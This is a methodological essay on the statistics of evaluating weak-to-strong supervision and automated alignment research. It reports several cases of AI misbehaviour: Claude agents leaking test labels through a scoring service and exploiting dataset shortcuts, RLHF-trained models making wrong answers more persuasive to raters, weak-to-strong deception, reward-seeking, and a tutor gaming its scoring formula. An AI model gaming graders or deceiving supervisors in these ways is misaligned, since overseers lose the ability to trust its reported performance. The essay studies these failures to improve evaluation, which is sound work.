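Yang and colleagues give no standard error for the ExOPD student's 2.0-point lead in mathematics. The lead is an average over four tests of 30 problems each, with 32 attempts at each problem. Whether it is statistically significant depends on how much the difference between the models' scores varied from problem to problem.

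| Standard deviation of per-problem differences | Standard error over 120 problems | Lead in standard errors | Chance of a gap this large between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.91 points | 2.2 | 3% |
| 20 points | 1.83 points | 1.1 | 27% |

In the published averages, the student led by 4.7, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.4 points on the four tests, which would fit a standard deviation of about 10 points per problem. But four numbers are too few to estimate this well, and anything from 6 to 38 points would be plausible.

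Randomness in the answers could produce much of this variation. If the problems ranged evenly from ones the models never solve to ones they always solve, two identical models that tried each problem 32 times would show per-problem differences with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A standard deviation of 20 points would mean that there were actual differences in which problems the student and teacher were good at.

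Yang and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing how many of the 32 attempts each model got right on each of the 120 problems. Those counts would also show whether a few problems explain the 2.0-point lead, which is equivalent to solving 2.4 more problems. A new test would need about 200 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point lead if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 800 if it is 20.

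### Questions, answers and training runs

Wang distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Some papers report the spread of scores over several runs of the same test, which measures only prediction noise. A model that always gave the same answers would have no spread, but a new set of questions could still change its rank.

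Sampling more answers per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so repeated answers are often worthwhile. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more repeatable, because this changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more between questions.

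Small tests are especially noisy. AIME24 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on its tests. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Changing the hardware alone moved one model's AIME24 score by up to 8 points.

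The same paper found that the improvements from several reinforcement learning methods were within the range of scores that the original model reached on different runs. This is a good reason to distrust a gain based on one run, and the paper recommends at least ten. But an average over many runs is much more precise than a single run, so a trained model's average can be within that range and still show a real improvement. The right comparison is between the trained model's average and the original model's average, with a paired standard error.

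Related questions can also make a result look more certain than it is. A reading test may have 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller's remedy is a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for the correlation between questions in the same group.

| Test | Related questions | Clustered standard error compared with the ordinary one |
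|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several about each passage | 3.05 times as large |
| MGSM | The same problem in ten languages | 1.88 times as large |
| RACE-H | Several about each passage | 1.10 times as large |

Researchers should likewise average repeated answers to one question and count the question once, because 32 attempts at each of 120 problems are not 3,840 independent problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error were understated by that much, a lead reported as 2.2 standard errors would be 0.9 to 1.3.

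None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The model's scores varied more between these runs than with any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, so a change in the reasoning language would have been easy to detect. Researchers therefore need to measure variation between runs separately for each property they care about.

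A *null test* is a simple check on the whole procedure that compares two things known to be the same. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses two samples from one model. For a claim about a training method, researchers could train two students with identical settings but different seeds. If many such pairs appear significantly different, the error bars are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument* also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as equivalence. A claim that a student "matches" its teacher needs such a limit, because a small, noisy test can miss even a large difference.

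### The best of many runs

Suppose a student is as good as its teacher, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. In a single run, the student has an even chance of outscoring the teacher. If the researchers keep the best run, the student's average lead grows quickly with the number of runs.

| Runs tried | Average lead of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
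| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |

An ordinary error bar around the best score doesn't correct for having selected it from several, because the error bar is calculated as if the researchers would have reported the score whatever it was. The problem can arise without dishonesty, and the runs don't have to be similar. Trying ten learning rates, ten checkpoints or ten benchmarks and reporting the most favorable result has much the same effect.

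Companies can do this on public leaderboards too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. If the variants had been equally good, the highest rating would on average have been about two standard errors too high. They probably differed in quality, so choosing the highest-rated one would also have found a better model. The bias is largest when the variants differ little in quality and the scores are noisy.

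Part of a high score from a lucky training seed can be real, because the seed may produce a better model than other runs of the same method. New questions will confirm that the model is better, but they won't show that the method is, since the next run may produce an ordinary model. Testing the method requires new seeds as well as new questions.

### Nine agents and one test set

The automated research project by Wen and colleagues is an example of a very fast search for a better student. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough for a training run to take under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The training examples came from two collections of human ratings, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined held-out examples from these collections with examples from two benchmarks, RM-Bench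 and RewardBench 2, which were meant to be *out of distribution*, or unlike the training data.

The human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 by tuning four published methods. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive the PGR.

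Both figures are the best of several attempts, but the agents made far more attempts than the people did. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat too high, although this kind of luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference from 0.23.

The better evidence comes from two tasks the researchers kept out of the search: judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and doing the same for programming problems. They applied two of the agents' methods to these tasks, allowing changes only to settings.

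| Method | Mathematics PGR | Code PGR |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method's result on code was still about double the human-tuned baseline's. The second method relied on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on code. If the researchers chose the new settings by their test scores, these results also reflect some selection, but much less than those of the original search.

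#### What the agents exploited

In the extreme case, agents picked their luckiest seed, used that model to train the next generation, and repeated the process, so each round selected for luck on the same test. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes this as a search that raises the measured score without raising quality.

Using many seeds can be legitimate. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained 16 copies of the student and averaged their predictions after discarding outliers. Averaging can improve the predictions by canceling out errors, and it doesn't require knowing which copy scored best on the test.

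The scoring service also leaked answers. If two sets of predictions differ on one yes-or-no question, the set with the higher score has the right answer. Some agents used this to recover the labels they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, about 10 over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and continued.

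Besides choosing the most common answer in mathematics, agents found a shortcut in the programming data. The solutions came from several language models to keep the student from learning one model's style. Agents grouped the solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were usually correct.

The usual defense against such shortcuts is an out-of-distribution test. The one for mathematics used problems from AIME, and the one for programming used harder problems from the same collection as the training data. The shortcuts worked on both, because the most common answer was still often right and a solution's style still indicated how likely it was to be correct. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern that the shortcut uses. For the programming task, a test could do this by using solutions from models that contributed nothing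 to the original data.

The random-label control would have helped here, because a student that ignores its teacher would score just as well with random labels. The control would also flag methods that draw only on the student's own knowledge. Those methods may be worthwhile, but the control would show that their gains shouldn't be credited to the weak teacher.

#### The production trial

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a half-point gain, which was within the noise. It used Anthropic's own training system and data on which answers people found helpful. Anthropic's summary describes it as a test of the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed. According to the technical account, however, the tested method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so it was not the one that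 had reached 0.97.

The method corrects the weak teacher's labels using the student's own opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time in such cases, while the untrained student gives B a 90% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule,

P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

The corrected label favors B. If the student had given B only a 55% chance, the same calculation would have left A at 66%, and the method would have kept the teacher's label. The student then trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction with the student's improved predictions.

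In the production trial, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They had asked it to choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first. This is plausible because a model may have the knowledge to pick the better answer and still show only a slight preference for it when it has to choose immediately. Letting the model reason before choosing would be an easy way to test this, but the researchers had not yet tried it.

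The method may have suited the small models and their data, or repeated scoring may have inflated its PGR of 0.78. The trial alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A gain within the noise also doesn't show that the method had no effect. A confidence interval would have shown how large a benefit the trial could rule out.

### Making a search harder to fool

The simplest control is to use each test set for only one purpose. *AIRA_2* (2026), a system for automated machine-learning research, scores candidates on one set of hidden labels during the search and uses a second set only to choose the final candidate. An external program does all the scoring. Choosing a winner on the second set also slightly biases the winner's score on that set, so the reported score should come from a third, unused set.

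Another approach is to reveal less about each score. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and predicting human preferences. In one version, the agents saw only whether each new model had beaten their previous best. On all eight tasks, they did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw the full scores.

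Restricting the feedback also limits how much the agents can learn about the test. If N is the number of possible feedback histories, n the number of test questions and δ the accepted chance of error, the difference between measured and true accuracy is at most

margin = √(ln(2N / δ) / (2n))

With 50 submissions and 5,000 questions, this gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first model, which the agent submits before receiving any feedback. By the seventh improvement, there are about 14 million possible histories and the margin is 4.7 points. Both margins assume a total error rate of 5%, divided equally among the seven improvements. The guarantee holds whatever strategy the agent uses, but the margin is too wide to confirm a two-point lead. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin.

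One-bit feedback alone would not have stopped the label recovery in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because changing one prediction and learning whether the score improved still reveals the correct label. The limit on submissions makes this harmless, since 50 submissions can reveal at most 50 of 5,000 labels.

Repeated testing causes less overfitting in ordinary research than one might expect. Bertran and colleagues found none even when agents saw full scores for up to several hundred attempts. They also cite a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little overfitting to the public leaderboards, and another in which improvements on old image-recognition tests mostly carried over to new ones. They attribute this to successful methods usually combining a few familiar choices, which leaves little room to memorize a test. Their agents also had at least 5,000 validation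 examples per task, which reduced the effect of luck, and a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches, which gave them less reason to chase lucky scores.

The results changed when the researchers told agents to maximize the validation score at all costs and gave them direct access to the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the models scored more than 10% better on those examples than on unseen ones. The researchers then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description, of at most 128 tokens, of each method. The agent failed to reproduce the score at all 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

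A fresh agent working from a short description is therefore a good test for memorized answers and lucky seeds. It would be much less useful for detecting dataset shortcuts, because a shortcut like "choose the most common answer" fits easily into 128 tokens. Finding such shortcuts requires entirely new datasets, preferably built by other people from other sources.

Researchers can also write down the method, the test, the number of seeds and the smallest lead that would count before they see the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner froze each method's description in this way, but still warned that the best score among roughly 150 methods is biased upward. For a fair final test, researchers would retrain the chosen method with new seeds and report the average of all the runs, including the bad ones.

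### Adding up the evidence from automated research

Automated research has an advantage over human research here because the system can record every attempt. Papers by people seldom mention all the methods that failed, so readers can't tell how many attempts the reported result was chosen from. With complete logs, readers can count the scored attempts and estimate how much of the best score could be due to chance.

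The logs don't make it easy to decide how much the results show when taken together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that researchers could become overconfident even if every individual result is correct within its stated uncertainty. The agents share the same weights, training data and methods, so the errors in their results are likely to be correlated. If the correlation is ρ, then k results provide as much evidence as

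k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Nine results with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8. Wen and colleagues' agents also shared a forum, code and a test set, so agreement among them is not nine separate confirmations. When the researchers didn't give the agents different starting directions, most of them soon settled on the same few ideas, and their best PGR was lower.

In practice nobody knows the correlation, and Bowkis and colleagues consider estimating it one of the hardest parts of judging automated research. A larger body of results can make it harder to estimate, because there are more shared assumptions to find. Repeating a result with a different model, new data and a separately written scoring program would make it less likely that one mistake affects both results.

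## Errors the supervisor cannot see

More runs and new questions reduce errors due to chance, but not errors that a scorer makes every time. Such errors matter most when the teacher scores student work that is too hard for it to check. The student's scores may then rise even if its work does not improve.

The share of answers that a supervisor approves is

approval = a × c + (1 − a) × m

Suppose half of a student's answers are correct, and the supervisor approves 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 60%. If the student learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that the supervisor approves 65% of them, the overall rate rises to 72.5% with no change in accuracy. An increase in accuracy from 50% to about 81% would have had the same effect, so the supervisor can't tell from the approval rate alone which change occurred.

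### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with people. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without being told which was which.

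For the reading task, 35 freelancers hired through Upwork saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The correct answers for the reading task came from three to five readers without a time limit, and the programs were checked with an average of 34 tests per problem.

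| Task and training signal | Approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless.

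The programming result shows how a model can learn to exploit a rater's habits. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. They were also harder to read, so raters depended more on those tests. On the reading task, the original model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and invented more convincing evidence for it.

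#### Could the student have known the answers?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a serious problem with the training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages to about a tenth of their usual length during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

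They then gave the full passage to both the student and the general reward model, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

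The original researchers reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argue that popular training software often truncates text, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage represents people who don't have time to check a long document.

That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, since the experiment is about supervisors who cannot check the answers. It doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the student. A student without the information needed to answer can only improve its score by sounding right, whereas the concern about advanced models is that they have information their supervisors lack. The most relevant experiment would give the full passage to the student but not to the reward model, and neither group reports one. The human study is still good evidence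 that training can make wrong answers more persuasive, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the student could have learned to answer correctly.

### What happens where the teacher is unsure

A student could also behave well on questions its teacher understands and badly on the rest. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weak-to-strong deception. In its experiments, a small model labeled which of two responses was less harmful, and a larger student trained on those labels. A second copy of the student trained on the same labels plus a competing goal, either preferring helpful answers on other data or earning extra reward for harmful choices. The researchers examined which correct answers became wrong under the competing goal.

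They counted a question as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. The *deception score* is then

deception score = answers lost on questions the student knows and the teacher doesn't / all answers lost

If the competing goal spoils 100 answers and 40 of them are on questions the student knows but its teacher doesn't, the score is 0.4. When the models were reward models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. A stronger student knows more that its teacher doesn't, so some of that rise would occur even if the spoiled answers were spread at random. But with GPT-2 XL as the teacher, the score grew faster than the number of questions only the student knew.

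A simpler explanation than deception is that the teacher's labels are weaker where it is unsure. This wouldn't require the student to work out what its teacher doesn't know and take advantage of it, as the word "deception" suggests. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 95% on one question and 55% on another, and the student learns to match it. A slight push from the competing goal will then reverse the student's second answer but not its first. The same pattern appeared when students saw only the teacher's choices, not its probabilities, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, an unsure teacher also makes more wrong choices, so the student would still learn those questions less firmly.

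Researchers could separate the two explanations by weakening the labels on randomly selected questions that the teacher answers well. If the losses move to those questions, the student is responding to the strength of its training. Under either explanation, the supervisor cannot detect much of the damage. Teaching the student through an intermediate-sized model reduced the scores but did not eliminate the effect. Training only on the teacher's correct, confident choices did not help.

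An analysis from April 2026 looked for blind spots without adding a competing goal. Using two safety preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, it counted cases where the student was confidently wrong while its teacher was unsure. Across four training pipelines, these errors were most strongly associated with the variance of the student's confidence, and less strongly with how closely that confidence followed the teacher's. High variance might therefore be a useful warning, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

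### Learning what the grader rewards

A high score doesn't show whether a student is trying to do the task or to satisfy its grader, because both aims usually lead to the same behavior. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, taught several versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which had no safety training, and later versions sided with the grader more often. A rising score from the same grader is therefore harder to interpret, because the training that improves a student's work may also make it more inclined to please the grader.

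The grader can also be a formula. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduces a score for how well an AI tutor adapts lessons to a learner. The tutor planned five activities and made five choices for each, such as how much guidance to give. The formula rated each choice from −1 to 1 according to the learner's situation, then averaged all 25 ratings.

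Researchers fine-tuned an open model to correct the cases in which a leading AI tutor scored worst. The average score on those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who did not know which version they were reading, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Their ratings of unmodified cases stayed the same, and a test of the open model before fine-tuning ruled out the change of model as the cause.

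The formula averaged scores as if the learner never improved, so it gave no credit for reducing support. Suppose it gives a beginner's lesson 0.6 for step-by-step guidance, 0.4 for coaching and 0.2 for independent work. A lesson that moves through all three as the learner improves averages 0.4, while one that repeats step-by-step guidance three times averages 0.6. The fine-tuned model learned to repeat the highest-scoring choice in every case, and educators noticed the repetition. Adjusting the formula for the learner's progress reduced the model's apparent gain but did not reverse it.

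### When the answer key is wrong

The opposite error makes a better student look worse. If the people who write the answer key are no more accurate than the teacher, the student will lose points for correct answers wherever the key is wrong.

Suppose a teacher answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and its student answers 95 correctly, but the answer key is also right on only 80. If the student's five errors are spread evenly, one falls among the 20 questions the key gets wrong. The student then agrees with the key on 76 questions where both are right and one where both are wrong, for a score of 77. The teacher's score depends on how many errors it shares with the key.

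| Key's 20 errors that the teacher shares | Teacher's score | Student's score | Student's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 68 | 77 | 9 |
| 10 | 80 | 77 | −3 |
| 20 | 100 | 77 | −23 |

When the answer key's errors are independent of both models' errors, the student's apparent lead on yes-or-no questions is its real lead multiplied by 2k − 1, where k is the key's accuracy. With a key that is 80% accurate, a real lead of 15 points appears as 9. Independent errors shrink a lead but do not reverse it unless the key is wrong more than half the time. Errors that the key shares with the teacher can reverse it even when the key is mostly right, and they are likely when the same kind of people label the teacher's training data and write the key.

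If an answer key is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, a student who answers every question correctly will score only 80. A student who scores 90 must have repeated at least ten of the key's mistakes, so a very high score against a poor key is a reason for suspicion.

The remedy is to have experts review the questions on which either model disagrees with the key, without telling them which answers came from the student, the teacher or the key. In the example, the student disagrees with the key on 23 questions and is right on 19 of them. The experts should also check a sample of the questions on which both models agree with the key, because all three answers can be wrong. Researchers should then rescore both models against the corrected key, since restoring points only to the student would bias the comparison in its favor.

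### Checks from outside the supervision

A useful check draws on information that the supervisor lacked. Reviewers with more time, the source documents or the means to run the work may be enough, even if they aren't famous experts. The readers who set the correct answers for Wen, Zhong and colleagues' passages differed from the raters mainly in having no time limit, and the 34 tests caught faults that two or three simple ones missed. Reviewers should also check some answers that the supervisor approved without hesitation.

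Answers to some tasks can be checked directly. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a forecast can be compared with what happens later. Nobody knows the outcome when the student makes a forecast, so neither the teacher's beliefs nor an annotator's mistakes can affect the answer key. But success on such tasks may not carry over to tasks without clear answers. Burns and colleagues' students, for instance, recovered much more of the gap on language questions than on predicting human preferences.

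Researchers can also plant known errors in both models' answers and count how many the supervisor misses. If the supervisor misses 20% of the errors in the teacher's answers and 50% of those in the student's, the student's higher approval rating is weak evidence that it is better. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that a detector based on a model's internal activations worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own model. Expert-confirmed mistakes that the student made on its own are a harder and more realistic test.

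Another control is to score students separately on the questions the teacher gets right and the questions it gets wrong. In the example below, the teacher is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions and grades two students against its own answers.

| | Right, of the 70 the teacher gets right | Right, of the 30 the teacher gets wrong | Real score | Score from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 68 | 21 | 89 | 77 |
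| Student B | 69 | 3 | 72 | 96 |

The teacher would choose student B, which has mostly copied the teacher's errors. The separate scores show that student A is much better where the teacher is wrong and almost as good elsewhere. If approval rises during training on the 30 questions but accuracy does not, the student is only becoming more convincing. The teacher scores zero on those questions because they were chosen from the ones it got wrong, so a fair comparison would let the teacher answer them again or use the student before training as the baseline.

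#### Asking a weak supervisor for less

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make the supervisor's job easier by using a small model as a critic, which only has to suggest how the stronger model might improve its answer. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the stronger model gave at least one acceptable answer in 16 attempts on 77.8% of prompts. With a criticism and a revision for each attempt, it did so on 90.8%.

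Much of that gain came from having a second try. The model still reached 88.0% when the researchers reused, where they could find one, a criticism that had led it to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Criticism mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where the model scored 83.8% without criticism, 90.4% with it and 83.3% with harmful criticism.

Jin and colleagues also train the stronger model on useful criticisms, but they keep a criticism only if the revised answer is correct, which requires an answer key. The method may help a supervisor who can't solve a problem but can recognize or look up the solution, though someone still has to know the right answer.

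### Unsupervised elicitation and human labels

If people's labels contain errors that nobody can see, one option is to train without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, report that a model trained on labels it generated itself can do better than one trained on human labels. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores each candidate set as

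score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labeled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. The weight α sets how much this term counts relative to contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises labels one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

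Whether this beats human supervision depends on what counted as correct.

| Task | Source of the correct answers | ICM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school mathematics | Official answers, with steps checked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0% | 78.1%, trained on correct labels |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | The benchmark's labels | 90.9% | 92.0%, trained on correct labels |
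| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | Majority vote of four people | 68.0% | 65.5%, trained on one person's label per example |
| Guessing which blogger is male | The bloggers' own reports | 79.7% | 80.5%, trained on correct labels; people scored 60% |

On the mathematics questions and TruthfulQA, ICM came close to training on correct labels but did not surpass it. On Alpaca it beat training on one person's labels, as judged by four people. This could be because its labels were less noisy than an individual's, rather than because it understood helpfulness better than people do. The lead is also small, at 2.5 points. With 933 test examples, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a paired comparison would be needed to tell whether the lead is more than chance.

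The blog task is the best evidence that the model surpassed people, because its answers don't depend on anyone's judgment of the text. But the five annotators did only slightly better than guessing. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-examined the method in January 2026 and found that the untrained model already scored about 75% with their prompt, compared with about 65% in the original paper. With that prompt, most of the model's advantage over people existed before any elicitation.

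Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reward model trained on ICM's labels scored 75.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart. The judge was the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its biases could have affected the result, and the result does not show which assistant people would prefer.

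A later version of the paper weakens the claim. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the base model and 5,000 training examples, human labels produced a better reward model on average, and the paper now claims only that the unsupervised assistant matches the human-supervised one. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so those labels evidently taught it something it could not supply by itself.

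#### How much the method contributes

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler ways of getting the same results. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones. The examples showed the model what kind of answer to give, even though the labels carried no information. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Nearly matching the results from correct labels on these benchmarks is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

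ICM's labels still have value, since in the original paper they worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. But the TruthfulQA result has a further problem, because the rule for finding contradictions used the correct labels to group answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the rule forces all of these to have the same label, a model that recognizes one as wrong also labels the others correctly.

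Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Stopping at the peak would again have required correct labels. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels added about 10 points, while their simple unsupervised methods gained much less or collapsed. They did not test ICM at that size.

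The labels that fit together best may describe something other than the truth. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that ICM did no better than chance when the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, since nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied data with a pattern more prominent than the truth. When they added a character's agreement to randomly chosen solutions to mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and other public statements were true, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

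Canavan and colleagues used a relative of ICM that needs less compute, so their results don't show exactly how ICM would perform. But any method that looks for coherent labels faces the same risk, since a consistent set of popular misconceptions is also coherent. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed where correct labels don't exist. Their added character suggests a check that doesn't need correct labels. Researchers can attach an irrelevant opinion to answers at random, run the method again and see whether its labels follow the opinion. If they do, the method has found the wrong concept, but even if they don't, it could still be following some other pattern that nobody thought to test.

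## Showing that a student is better aligned

Honesty and harmlessness are harder to compare than accuracy because they describe how a model behaves across situations, including many that no test contains. They also depend on more than correctness. An answer is honest if it matches what the model believes, whether or not it is true. To show that a student is more honest than its teacher, researchers have to find out what each model believes and check whether it still says what it believes when it has a reason to lie.

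Serious failures are also rare. Suppose a teacher does something harmful in one conversation in 1,000 and its student in one in 2,000. An audit of 500 conversations with each model has a 61% chance of finding no failures by the teacher and a 78% chance of finding none by the student. If it finds none for a model, that model's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Researchers would need about 47,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

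Testers usually save effort by choosing scenarios that provoke failures. But a student that does better than its teacher in these scenarios may not do better with ordinary users. Provocative scenarios are also easier to recognize as tests, and a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it.

### Safety tests that measure capability

A more capable student can score higher on a safety test without being better aligned. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. Their capability score was the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models (the first principal component), which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test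 and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which ranges from −100% (reversed) to 100% (identical).

| Safety test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, facts given | Uses the facts and not a stereotype | 77% |
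| Jailbreaks written by people | Declines disguised harmful requests | −31% |
| BBQ, facts missing | Doesn't fill the gap with a stereotype | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 68% on average, so the first four safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. About half of all the safety tests were closely tied to capability. A weak-to-strong student is more capable than its teacher by design, so it should do better on TruthfulQA whatever its training taught it about honesty. If it is also less sycophantic than its teacher, that is stronger evidence of better alignment, because it goes against the trend.

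The choice of formula can create the same problem. The *Brier score*, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A student that is right 90% of the time but always gives 100% confidence is overconfident by 10 points, yet it scores 0.10 and so looks better calibrated than its teacher. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

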